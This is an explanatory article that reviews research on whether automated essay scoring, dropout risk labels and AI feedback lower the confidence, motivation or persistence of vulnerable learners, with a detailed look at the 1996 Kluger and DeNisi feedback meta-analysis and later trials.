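# Psychological harm from automated assessment and feedback to vulnerable users

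## Automated assessment, vulnerable users and how harm is measured

Automated assessment is the use of software to score, classify or rank a person's work, skills or prospects. Several American states use it to mark essays in their school exams. Other systems estimate which pupils will fail to graduate, suggest careers, or rate how well an employee handled a sales call. Many of the results are unwelcome, and researchers have asked whether they do psychological harm by lowering people's confidence, causing distress or leading them to give up.

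The concern is greatest for vulnerable users, who are more likely than average to be harmed by a low score because of past low achievement, poor mental health, age, poverty or insecure status. It is also greater in unsupervised deployment, where no teacher, counsellor or other responsible person checks what the software tells each user. Much of the relevant research is about feedback from teachers and experimenters. A 1996 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found that feedback interventions, in which someone tells a person how well they performed a task, often lowered performance.

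### Four kinds of system

Automated marking assigns a score to a piece of work, usually typed writing. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure for that state's school tests. Developers train a scoring engine on human-marked answers from a trial run of each question, until its marks match the human ones about as often as two humans' marks match each other. A long answer in reading and language arts earns up to three points for the development of ideas and up to two for language. The engine also calculates a confidence value for each mark and flags odd answers, such as those that are very short or mostly copied from the exam passage. Flagged and low-confidence answers go to human scorers, who read at least a quarter of all answers and whose marks override the engine's. School districts receive the results, with a report for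 each student. A family that doubts a mark can have the district request a human rescoring, for a fee that the agency waives if the mark changes.

In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90 percent of the essays in the 2025 state examinations, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* (2026).

Risk prediction uses records instead of answers. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used a pupil's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results from the previous year, along with the school attended and demographic data. It gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. A score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The state turned the score into a risk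 label, a category assigned to a person based on a score or prediction. Pupils were "high risk" if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate" otherwise.

Under the rule, a pupil with a score of 70 and a margin of 5 counted as high risk, although seven in ten such pupils would graduate on time. For those seven, the label was a false alarm. The labels were for school and district staff, who could open secure online reports on about 225,000 pupils, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). The state withdrew the data in October 2023 while it considered the system's future.

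Career guidance software takes in a user's qualifications, interests and work history, or just a typed question, and suggests occupations, courses or vacancies. Half of the public employment services in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, use AI, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*. Employment office staff work with that output, but when young people put career questions to general chatbots, often nobody else sees the answer. The University of Warwick's *Developing an evaluation framework for large-language model careers advice* reports that around 33 percent of students use such tools for guidance and that the people who run careers services lack evidence on how well the tools perform. Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI* warns of ill-informed decisions based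 on biased and inaccurate data, and recommends that every young person also have access to a human adviser.

Skills coaching software assesses how people perform in a job or a course. It scores particular skills from recordings or transcripts of sales calls, practice conversations and exercises, and usually suggests improvements. The worker sees the results, and in many workplaces the manager can too, so feedback meant for learning may also affect the worker's pay or position.

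### Confidence, distress and dropout

Self-efficacy, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular task. Researchers measure it by asking about a specific task. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy*, Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025) gave 154 student teachers a six-question test on the Pythagorean theorem. Before the test, the students rated from 0 to 4 how confident they were of solving one question, two questions, and so on up to all six. Their self-efficacy score was the average of those ratings.

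Self-concept is a person's general view of how able they are in a field, so it is broader than self-efficacy. In *Juxtaposing math self-efficacy and self-concept as predictors of long-term achievement outcomes*, Parker, Marsh and colleagues (2014) used measures of both beliefs from 10,370 Australian 15-year-olds. For self-efficacy, the teenagers rated their confidence that they could work out the price of a television after a 30 percent discount. For self-concept, they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I learn mathematics quickly".

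Bong and Skaalvik (2003), in *Academic Self-Concept and Self-Efficacy*, describe self-concept as fairly stable, focused on the past and based heavily on comparison with other people, while self-efficacy is focused on the future and changes easily. They also argue that self-efficacy feeds into self-concept over time. One would therefore expect a single score to change self-efficacy within minutes, but self-concept to change only after a long run of scores. In the Australian data, both beliefs, measured at 15, predicted students' ranking at the end of school even after Parker and colleagues allowed for earlier achievement and family background. This is only a correlation, however, and an earlier meta-analysis that they cite put the average effect of such beliefs on achievement at only 0.08.

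Distress covers anxiety, low mood and stress. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or by counting clinical diagnoses, and the choice of measure determines what they can find. In the experiment by Ernst and colleagues, student teachers rated their current mood on twenty adjectives, such as "proud" and "guilty", straight after seeing their results. The PHQ-9, a common screening questionnaire for depression, covers nine symptoms over the previous two weeks. Diagnoses are stronger evidence than either questionnaire, but medical records leave out people who never see a doctor.

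Dropout means leaving a course, school or programme before finishing it, and researchers usually measure it from enrolment records. The Wisconsin score instead predicted graduation within four years, so a pupil who graduated after five would count as a failure without having dropped out.

A short questionnaire after one task is weak evidence of whether feedback leads to depression or leaving school, partly because these outcomes take longer to appear. Guilt can pass within hours, whereas depression lasts for weeks. Leaving school can lie years ahead. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, about 6,000 pupils a year drop out of the state's public schools, most of them in the last two grades, although the warning signs typically appear in the middle grades. Small studies can also miss a small increase in the number of students who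 leave. Suppose that 5 percent of students normally leave a course and that harsh feedback raises this to 6 percent. With 77 people in each group, researchers would expect about four departures in one group and between four and five in the other, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Lower confidence does not necessarily make students give up. At the end of their study, Ernst and colleagues offered the students the correct solutions, and only 13 of the 154 declined. Whether the feedback had been too harsh or too kind had no detectable effect on that choice.

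### Who receives the low verdicts

Low achievers receive most of the negative verdicts because they are more likely to fail each test. Over ten tests, a pupil with an 80 percent chance of passing each one will fail about two, while a pupil with a 30 percent chance will fail about seven. Risk prediction adds to the count because it is based partly on past test results, so a pupil who has already received low marks is then labelled at risk because of them.

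Low-achieving students are a large group. In the 2025 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, 19.7 percent of students in member countries fell below the baseline level in all three subjects (science, reading and mathematics), up from 16 percent in 2022. Socio-economically disadvantaged students scored 85 points lower in science than advantaged students, against an average score of 482. But family background accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in science scores within countries, so a system that used poverty as a proxy for low achievement would misjudge many students.

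Learners who get the most negative feedback may also be the least able to use it. Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, write that a learner has to notice feedback, read it, make sense of it and accept it before acting on it. They write that learners with high mathematics anxiety or a low mathematics self-concept may disengage from corrections, while those with high self-efficacy tend to respond with more positive emotions and find feedback more useful. Some psychologists have proposed that group membership can also make people vulnerable through stereotype threat, in which fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group lowers performance.

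### Routes to harm

An automated assessment can hurt someone because it is correct. For example, a pupil who gets a low mark for a weak essay might conclude that there is no point in trying again. More accurate software would not help this pupil, but presenting the result differently, or not showing a bare score, might.

Wrong scores are a separate problem. In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). That is fewer than one in 500, but individual errors could be large. A district official reread one essay that had received zero out of seven and gave it six. An elementary school teacher in Lowell had noticed that some scores did not fit the essays while the results were still preliminary, and the state resolved the fault in early August.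 Families usually receive full reports in the fall, so most of the pupils probably never saw the wrong scores.

The frequency of such errors is harder to establish. In 2024 the Dallas school district asked Texas to have humans rescore 4,600 tests, and about 44 percent received higher marks, Government Technology reported. That share does not apply to all Texas essays, because Dallas had to pay $50 for every test whose mark did not rise and so had good reason to send only those it most doubted. Two human scorers also disagree at times. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) found the same year's scoring accurate, reliable and fair, with every question meeting the agency's criteria on a random sample. Both findings can be true if the errors cluster in unusual essays. In both states, correction depended on an adult who knew the pupil's work or was willing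 to risk a fee. A person using a chatbot alone has no such adult to help, and legislators have begun to impose duties on some uses of this kind.

A verdict can also harm a person by changing how other people treat them. Teachers in Wisconsin could see a pupil's "high risk" label, so it could affect the pupil even if the pupil never knew about it. They might arrange extra help, or they might expect less of the pupil and assign easier work. Asking the pupil about confidence that week would not detect this harm, so researchers have to look at later grades and graduation.

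### Effect sizes and experiments

Studies of these questions often report an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If one class averages 60 on a test, another averages 55, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If scores are normally distributed, the average pupil in the weaker class would score below about 69 percent of the stronger class. In the study by Parker and colleagues, more than a third of participants had left by the age of 19. Compared with those who stayed, those who left had started with lower achievement, self-efficacy and self-concept, and poorer backgrounds, with *d* between 0.46 and 0.62. Long studies therefore tend to lose the people whom a low score might harm most.

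An effect size measures a gap but does not identify its cause. To find the cause, researchers prefer a randomised experiment, which assigns people to groups by chance. Suppose 200 pupils hand in an essay, and each is assigned by coin toss to receive either a mark or only written comments. Both groups start with an average confidence of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Afterwards, the pupils with marks average 2.4 and those with comments 2.7. The mark lowered confidence by 0.3 compared with comments alone. The other 0.3 of the fall happened in both groups, so the mark cannot explain it.

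Researchers cannot ethically assign children at random to years of failing grades, so they look for natural experiments, in which a rule or reform assigned people to conditions almost by chance. For example, a college might send a warning letter to every applicant who scores below 50 on an entrance test but admit everyone. Students who score 49 and 50 hardly differ, since one lucky guess can separate them. If 300 of 2,000 students with 49 leave within a year, compared with 220 of 2,000 with 50, the letter probably explains the gap of four percentage points, provided that nothing else changes at 50 and nobody can manipulate which side of the cutoff a score falls on. Researchers can make a similar comparison when a reform reaches some regions or year groups before others.

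A simple before-and-after comparison lacks this protection and can mislead, as the experiment by Ernst and colleagues shows. After the first six questions, the student teachers saw a score on screen, which was correct for some and which the researchers had shifted by up to three points in either direction for others. Average self-efficacy then fell from 2.63 to 1.93, or about one standard deviation. But the average includes students who had received flattering scores, and between the two measurements everyone had also sat a hard test on which they solved fewer than half of the questions. Because no group went without feedback, the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the test, tiredness or the score on screen.

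The comparison between students is much more informative because the shifts of their scores away from their real performance were random, apart from a slight imbalance that the analysis corrects for. A shift one standard deviation more favourable to the student went with self-efficacy about half a standard deviation higher before the second test.

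## The 1996 meta-analysis that found feedback often lowers performance

In the experiment by Ernst and colleagues, a false score changed how confident student teachers felt. Feedback can also change how well people perform. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled experiments on this effect and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of comparisons.

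The older view went back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. He argued that positive feedback acts as a reward and negative feedback as a punishment, so both should improve performance. In 1956 the psychologist R. B. Ammons reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that feedback increases learning and motivation. Kluger and DeNisi criticise his use of the evidence in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), a short account of their work. One of his examples was an early automated marking machine that showed students whether they had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Ammons mentioned only its benefit, although its inventor, Sidney Pressey, had reported that it usually helped students learn but sometimes held them back, for instance with Russian vocabulary.

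### The 607 comparisons

Kluger and DeNisi reviewed about 3,000 papers and technical reports. They kept a study only if it compared performance with and without feedback, did not combine feedback with another treatment, had at least ten participants and reported enough data to calculate an effect size. Only 131 reports qualified, but many contained several comparisons, so they yielded 607 effect sizes. These drew on 23,663 observations of more than 12,000 people, since experimenters often measured the same person more than once.

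The average effect was *d* = 0.41 in favour of feedback. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66 percent of those who received none. But the individual effects varied widely, and more than a third were negative, meaning that feedback lowered performance.

That share is a proportion of comparisons, not people, so it does not mean that feedback harms one pupil in three. Whether an experiment's average effect is positive or negative, feedback may have affected many of its participants in the opposite direction. A negative effect can also occur when everyone improves with practice, if people who received feedback improve less than those who received none. Some of the negative effects were very small, and because each report supplied between four and five effects on average, a single unusual experiment could add several to the count.

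Chance accounts for some of the negative results but not most of them. The average comparison had only 39 observations. If the true effect were 0.41 everywhere and each experiment had about 20 people per group, the measured effects would scatter around 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and roughly one in ten would fall below zero. Kluger and DeNisi found more than three times that share.

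Information about failure and information about success had, on average, the same effect on performance. Something other than whether the news was good or bad had to explain why feedback helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi proposed what they called feedback intervention theory. It starts from the idea that people compare their performance with a standard, such as a pass mark, last year's result or what their parents expect. Feedback can reveal a gap between the two, and people then try to get rid of it. They have four ways of doing so:

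- They can put in more effort or change how they work.
- They can lower the standard, for instance by deciding that 4 out of 10 is good enough.
- They can reject the feedback as wrong or unfair.
- They can give up the goal altogether.

Teachers and software designers hope that people will respond to feedback with more effort. Lowering the standard or rejecting the score can make a person feel better without improving the work. Rejection is sometimes reasonable, as it would have been for the Massachusetts pupil whose essay wrongly received zero. Giving up is the response closest to dropping out, although abandoning a laboratory puzzle is a much smaller step than leaving school.

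People's choice of response depends partly on what they are thinking about. Attention is limited, and only the gaps that people attend to affect their behaviour. Kluger and DeNisi distinguish three levels of attention. At the lowest level, people think about the details of the task, such as which formula to use. At the middle level, task motivation, they think about the goal and how hard to try. At the highest level, the self, they wonder whether they are clever or what other people think of them.

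Feedback can move attention between levels. The theory's main prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves up from the task towards the self. Thoughts about the self take concentration away from the task and provoke emotions that can interfere with performance.

The theory also suggests why the sign of feedback, positive or negative, predicts so little. In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi distinguish how pleasant feedback feels from how much it arouses people. A pupil who expected 5 out of 10 will be pleased with 9 and unhappy with 1, but both scores are four points from the expected one, so they should produce about the same arousal. Pleasant feelings might help with creative work while arousal might harm performance, so good and bad news could each help or hurt depending on the task. Kluger and DeNisi offered this as an initial explanation that still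 needed testing.

### When feedback helped and when it did not

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi compared the average effects of feedback with and without particular features. For complexity and threat to self-esteem, they compared studies with high ratings to those with low ratings.

| Feature of the feedback or task | Average *d* with the feature | Average *d* without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging wording | −0.14 | 0.33 |
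| Praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| High threat to self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| High task complexity | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Delivery by computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Goal-setting alongside the feedback | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Discouraging wording was the only feature in the table with an average below zero. Feedback with praise did little better than no feedback, which is hard to explain if people simply respond well to good news. According to the theory, both results occur because harsh criticism and praise draw attention to the person. Clear goals should keep attention on the task, and Kluger and DeNisi advise practitioners to give feedback only alongside such goals.

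Task complexity made the largest difference. On simple or familiar tasks, thinking about oneself may help, much as an audience can improve a well-practised performance. On complex tasks, it uses up mental resources that people need for the task. Kluger and DeNisi conclude that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from its usual forms. Writing an essay and planning a career are both complex, so the average of 0.55 for simple tasks is a poor guide to how well software feedback will work on them.

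The result for computers looks reassuring for automated assessment. The theory can explain it, since people have less reason to worry about what someone else thinks of them when the feedback comes from a machine. But the experiments were done before 1996, when software could check an answer but could not comment fluently on the person who gave it. A chatbot that tells users they are talented, or that they seem to be struggling, may draw their attention to themselves as a teacher can.

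These comparisons are also weaker evidence than the experiments they draw on. Experimenters often assigned feedback at random within a study, but nobody randomly assigned which studies used praise, and experimenters who used it may also have chosen different tasks or younger participants. Kluger and DeNisi used the wording and the setting to infer what people paid attention to, instead of measuring it. They also admit that they have no good theory of tasks, so they could not say, for example, which features make feedback work differently for playing tennis and for managing employees.

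### One low score with three messages

Suppose a marking program gives an essay 2 points out of 5 when the pupil was hoping for 4. The theory predicts that pupils will react differently to the same two-point gap depending on the message shown with the score.

The program might add, "Your second paragraph makes a claim without evidence. Add an example from the passage." This keeps the pupil's attention on the details of the task and describes something the pupil can do straight away, so revising the essay is an easy way to close the gap.

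If the message is "You need 4 to pass, and you can try again next week", the pupil will probably think about the goal and about trying harder. That may be enough for someone who rushed the essay. A pupil who had already worked hard still does not know what to change and might get another 2, which would make it more tempting to settle for a 3 or decide that the program is unfair.

A third version might read, "You did worse than 85 percent of pupils your age. Writing is not one of your strengths." This is a judgement of the person and contains no advice. While writing the next essay, the pupil may worry about ability instead of thinking about the argument. Nobody can change a ranking or a supposed lack of talent by next week, so the pupil has more reason to decide that writing does not matter, dismiss the score or stop trying.

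Some pupils would still work harder to prove the program wrong. The theory allows for that too, which is a weakness, because with four possible responses it can fit almost any result unless researchers predict beforehand which response they expect and from whom. Past results, as well as wording, can influence where pupils direct their attention. A pupil who has failed seven of the last ten tests may read "2 out of 5" as a judgement of ability even when the program adds no comment.

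### Later meta-analyses

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of feedback in education, with more than 61,000 participants. The average effect on learning was 0.48, close to the 1996 figure but well below the 0.70 to 0.79 in Hattie's earlier, widely cited summaries. Those summaries averaged whole meta-analyses, so they could count the same study more than once.

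Wisniewski and colleagues included the educational studies from Kluger and DeNisi's data, so their agreement with the 1996 meta-analysis does not independently confirm it. They also accepted simple before-and-after comparisons, which are less reliable than experiments. Like Kluger and DeNisi, they found that effects varied greatly. The amount of information in the feedback explained a substantial part of this variation. Feedback had less effect on motivation and behaviour than on cognitive and physical skills, so a rise in test scores is poor evidence that pupils want to continue.

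Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, directly examined intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Researchers measure it by asking people about it or by seeing how long they continue when they are free to stop. The 78 studies randomly assigned people to receive negative feedback, positive feedback, a neutral remark or nothing. Fong and colleagues report their results as *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

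Across 45 samples, negative feedback did not significantly change motivation compared with neutral feedback or none. Across 100 samples, people who received negative feedback were less motivated than those who received positive feedback (*g* around −0.37). Part of that difference comes from positive feedback increasing motivation. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) found that positive feedback increased reported interest (effect size 0.31) and the time people chose to spend on a task (0.33). Praise can therefore make people more willing to continue even when it does little for their performance, as in the 1996 results.

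Negative feedback had a much larger effect on how competent people felt. It lowered perceived competence by between 0.90 and 1.00 compared with positive feedback, and by about 0.5 compared with neutral feedback or none. The second figure comes from only eight samples, and the effect was not distinguishable from zero in one of the two statistical models Fong and colleagues used. People can evidently feel less able yet stay interested, which fits the experiment by Ernst and colleagues, where most student teachers still wanted to see the correct solutions.

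The average for motivation may also hide some harm. In the three studies that measured motivation before and after feedback, it fell by about 0.4 after negative feedback and did not change significantly without any. Fong and colleagues warn that these few studies may not be typical.

In seven samples where everyone received negative feedback, people who also received advice on how to improve were much more motivated than those who did not (an effect size of about 0.9). In one of these experiments, people who had done badly on a word-search puzzle were either told only that their result was poor or also told that it helps to look for words running diagonally upwards. In four samples, comments that combined high standards with confidence in the student's ability also helped. Both results support telling pupils what evidence is missing rather than describing their weaknesses.

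The two meta-analyses differ on feedback given by computer. When Fong and colleagues compared negative feedback with neutral feedback or none, criticism in person did not reduce motivation, while criticism on paper, on a screen or in a recording lowered it by almost 0.5. They had expected the opposite, because criticism in front of another person can be embarrassing. They suggest that someone's presence may show that the criticism is meant to help. The finding does not directly contradict the 1996 result, since people can perform better on a task while enjoying it less. It is also fragile, because only eight samples involved feedback that was not in person, few enough for one or two unusual experiments to matter, and the difference disappeared when the comparison was with positive feedback.

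*The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 meeting of 50 researchers, who saw no clear consensus on what makes feedback effective across different settings. Explanations, hints and worked examples generally do better than telling learners only whether they were right, although scores alone can also help, including in automated essay marking. Some participants warned against treating the meta-analyses as conclusive, because many of the underlying studies may be too small and the pooled results may be biased. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) found no significant difference in performance between people who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback.

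### Distress and vulnerable people

Most of this research measures performance or motivation, not distress. A pupil's marks can improve while the pupil becomes more anxious, or fall without the pupil being upset. At the 2025 meeting, one researcher presented a study in which negative feedback lowered students' self-efficacy and made them feel threatened, and the students did not use it. Meyer and colleagues also report calls for a large international trial and for studies that measure emotion and motivation alongside performance.

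Stockholm University's *The potentially harmful effects of negative feedback* describes a review that found unintended effects on students' self-concept, thinking, feelings and behaviour. Eleven of the reviewed studies described a threat to self-concept, and one student who had received mostly critical comments on written work wondered, "Maybe it's just I'm rubbish". These accounts show that students can turn criticism of their work into a judgement of themselves, but the review set out to collect examples of harm, so it can't establish how common such harm is.

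The experiments on negative feedback also differ greatly from the experience of a pupil who gets low marks year after year. Every study that Fong and colleagues included gave false feedback in a laboratory, and most participants received it once, straight after the task. False feedback is useful because it separates the effect of the message from the effect of being weak at something. But an experimenter's score does not decide anyone's grade or job, and researchers can't infer the effect of repeated genuine scores from a single false one.

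Some evidence suggests that age matters. In four samples of school-age children, perceived competence was nearly 1.9 lower after negative feedback than after positive feedback. The difference among college students was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Four samples are too few to estimate reliably how much more sensitive children are. The children's motivation did not fall more than the college students' did.

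Evidence on other kinds of vulnerability is thinner still. Kluger and DeNisi based their remark about the people who need feedback most on how difficult or unfamiliar the tasks were, not on participants' mental health, income or past failures. Fong and colleagues looked for studies comparing people of different ability or motivation, but found too few to analyse.

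## AI-scored writing feedback for pupils who scored zero

In *(De)motivating zero-performing students with negative feedback*, Steinbach, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2025) studied 105 pupils, aged about 14, who had all scored zero on a writing task in English. Their failure was real rather than invented by experimenters. The pupils received automated negative feedback, which included a red cross marking the failure for some of them, and then wrote a second text.

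The pupils' scores improved from the first text to the second, while their self-concept for this kind of task fell, as did its intrinsic value (how interesting or enjoyable they found it). Both fell further among the pupils who did not see the red cross, the opposite of what Steinbach and colleagues had expected.

### Why hiding the cross may not help

The expectation was reasonable because a red cross is a conspicuous sign of failure, and feedback intervention theory predicts that such threats turn people's attention towards themselves. *When computers give feedback*, a description of a doctoral project at IPN, a German education research institute, notes that theory gives reasons to expect harm to weaker test takers' emotions and motivation, but that few studies had tested this.

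Perhaps pupils could see from the cross that this text had not met the standard. Without the cross, they had to work out from the message how they had done, and a pupil who is used to failing might conclude that the criticism applied to their English in general. Researchers could test this by asking pupils what they thought the message meant.

A clear failure on the first text also gives pupils something to compare the second with, so they can notice if it went better. Steinbach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that information about performance may itself motivate pupils.

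Alternatively, pupils may have found the cross easier to dismiss than a written explanation. If so, the cross would be a poor remedy, because pupils who reject feedback are unlikely to learn much from it.

Chance could also explain part of the difference. In a simple comparison of two groups of about 52 pupils each, chance alone produces a gap of *d* = 0.38 or more about one time in twenty. Self-concept and intrinsic value moved in the same direction, but this adds little evidence because both measures came from the same pupils, and people who feel able at a task tend to enjoy it. Designers would do better to wait for a second experiment before they put red crosses back.

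### What is missing without a comparison group

Every pupil received negative feedback, so the study can only compare the two versions with each other. As in the experiment by Ernst and colleagues, the difficult tasks themselves could explain the fall.

The rise in scores is just as hard to interpret. The pupils started at zero, so their average could only rise or stay the same. Suppose a pupil scores at least one point on half of all writing tasks. If researchers select that pupil because of a zero, the pupil has an even chance of scoring higher next time without having learned anything.

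A third group that wrote both texts and received its feedback only at the end would have solved both problems. When researchers cannot withhold feedback, they can sometimes compare people just above and just below a cut-off. In *Normatively Framed Relative Performance Feedback* (Brade, Himmler and Jäckle, 2018), first-year university students learned how their course credits compared with those of other students. Performance improved only among students who received good news, and a comparison around the cut-off between good and bad news indicated that the news itself caused the improvement. But students near such a cut-off are not the weakest, and researchers cannot make this comparison among pupils who all scored zero.

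A fall in self-concept may not always be harmful. A pupil who scored zero may have thought the text was quite good, and a lower opinion would then be more accurate. Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*, had 459 upper secondary students write an essay in English, judge its quality and revise it. A randomly chosen group received feedback from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and the rest revised without feedback. On average, the feedback did not make students better judges of their own work. It did help those whose first judgement had been far off, compared with similar students who received none. Students who had judged themselves accurately became less accurate after feedback, although this result came from an exploratory analysis. Accurate self-assessment helps pupils decide what to revise, but it would not make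 up for the loss of interest that Steinbach and colleagues found.

### Trials that separated out weak students

Riezebos, Renting and colleagues (2023) tested automated emails in three first-year business modules at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands (*Adverse effects of personalized automated feedback*). Each module had a midterm exam three or four weeks before the final exam. All students received an email with their midterm grade, and a randomly chosen group also received comments on the module's six to ten learning objectives. The comments began with what the student had mastered and ended with what was below standard and how to improve it. For each objective, the system picked a comment matching one of three performance levels, which does not require AI. The emails came from the lecturer's account and read like personal messages, so students did not know that software had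 assembled them.

More students missed the final exam in the groups that received comments:

| Module | Grade only | Grade and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Management science | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Supply chain operations | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| Statistics | 3.7% | 8.1% |

Among the lowest-scoring third of students, the increase was statistically significant in the last two modules. Low scorers who received comments and sat the exam did no better than those who had received only a grade. The paper's abstract mentions "lower attrition rates" for weak students who received feedback, but its results and discussion report higher rates.

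Both groups knew their grades, so any real effect came from the comments, not the low mark. Students below standard on most objectives would have received the longest lists of things to fix. But the evidence is thin. In statistics, ten of 128 students with comments missed the exam, compared with five of 142 without. In supply chain operations, student numbers elsewhere in the paper imply rates of 7.8 percent with comments and 7.0 percent without, a much smaller gap than the table shows. Researchers would need about 550 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 percent. Missing one exam is also less serious than leaving university.

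Extra comments did little for weak writers in a German trial either. Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues (2025), in *How to support at-risk writers*, taught a short course on writing arguments in English to 202 pupils in Year 9, at schools in disadvantaged areas. They classed the half with the lower scores on a first test as at risk. On average, these pupils had achieved less than 15 percent of the possible marks. The trial did not use AI: two researchers taught the lessons and gave the feedback. They randomly assigned pupils to one of four conditions:

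- a checklist of twelve criteria, each marked "yes", "partly" or "not yet", together with a model essay
- comments in the margins of the pupil's own essay
- the checklist, the model essay and the comments
- the lessons alone, with no individual feedback

From the first draft to the last revision, at-risk writers with the checklist and model essay gained almost nine points on a 24-point scale. The other three groups gained between four and five, so pupils who received comments improved about as much as those who received no individual feedback. Adding comments to the checklist seemed to cancel its benefit for weak writers, although stronger writers did well with both. Peltzer and colleagues suggest that weak writers already have too much to think about, and that a checklist helps them tackle one problem at a time.

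The checklist was also blunt, since a weak essay could be marked "not yet" on many criteria. Even so, the at-risk writers' self-efficacy went from 3.9 to 4.0 on a six-point scale, with no significant difference between the conditions, and their enjoyment of writing was stable. This fits the idea that pupils can cope with a clear verdict if it concerns particular parts of the task. But unlike a pupil alone with a marking program, these pupils had a teacher in the room and more than four hours of lessons on how to meet the criteria. Enjoyment fell slightly among the stronger writers across the four conditions, possibly because of the amount of writing. This supports the suspicion that the tasks themselves caused some of the loss of interest in the red-cross experiment.

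*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports two five-week physics trials in which generative AI helped high school students, 387 in total. In the first, 121 students had to use a system that chose material for them. Low achievers who received AI-generated hints on how to approach a problem, without the solution, improved their physics results (*d* = 0.67). Other students received ordinary workbook answers, which included the solution, and the results of the medium achievers among them fell (*d* = −0.54).

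In the second trial, 266 students could ask the AI for help whenever they wanted. High achievers improved (*d* = 0.38), while lower achievers lost some of their autonomy, or ability to direct their own learning (*d* = −0.38). The part of autonomy that covers planning and checking one's own work fell further (*d* = −0.55). This suggests that lower achievers do better when the system decides what help they get, as it did in the first trial, but the trials differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gain from hints in the first trial is also uncertain, because its 121 students were divided among three levels of achievement and at least two kinds of help, leaving about 20 per group at most. With so few students, a measured effect of 0.67 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3.

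The hints may have done weak students some good because, unlike a score, a hint gives the student something to do next. The physics trials do not show how these students would have reacted if the AI had also told them they were failing.

Some pupils ignore feedback from software. EducationHQ's *Sobering new study calls into question the effectiveness of teacher feedback* describes research on 937 German pupils who received computer feedback on a writing task and had a chance to revise. About 20 percent changed nothing, and 47 percent of those who revised failed to improve their text. Stronger pupils were less likely to improve than weaker ones, perhaps because their texts had less room for improvement. Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding individual differences in students' responses to technology-based feedback*, propose that hope for success and fear of failure could help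 explain who benefits. Pupils who leave a text unchanged may have given up, but they may also have been bored or disagreed with the comments.

### AI feedback compared with a teacher's

Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, tested whether feedback motivates students less when it comes from a machine. They randomly assigned 312 first-year university students to receive essay feedback from a language model, essay feedback from a teacher or no feedback, and analysed the results of the 287 who finished. A week after writing the essay, students in the first two groups received about 300 words of printed comments based on the same criteria, and knew whether a person or a machine had written them. They then filled in questionnaires and revised their essays, which two raters marked without knowing which feedback each student had received.

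| Average result | No feedback | AI | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised essay (0 to 100, adjusted) | 48.3 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 4.90 | 5.16 |

Essays revised with AI feedback were about as good as those revised with the teacher's. Liu and Shi had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.35 standard deviations would not matter in practice, and a statistical test ruled out anything larger. Essays revised with either kind of feedback were about 0.6 standard deviations better than those revised without any. Students who received AI feedback were less motivated than those who received the teacher's (*d* = 0.31), but more motivated than those who received none (*d* = 0.35).

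Liu and Shi attribute the motivation gap to relatedness, a sense of connection to other people that some psychologists regard as a basic need. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether the feedback made students feel that someone cared about their writing. Students who had heard from the teacher scored 0.53 points higher on relatedness than those who had heard from the AI, although both groups found the comments equally useful. Each additional point of relatedness went with 0.48 points more motivation. Multiplying 0.53 by 0.48 gives 0.25, almost the whole motivation gap of 0.26.

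The calculation does not prove that relatedness caused the gap. Students answered both sets of questions at the same time, and those who enjoyed the task may have felt more connected for that reason. Only one teacher wrote comments, so the advantage may reflect that teacher more than human feedback in general. A better test would give everyone the same comments and vary only whether a teacher appears to endorse them. In Groningen, low scorers missed the exam more often even though students believed that the comments came from their lecturer, so an apparently personal message is evidently not enough to keep weak students going.

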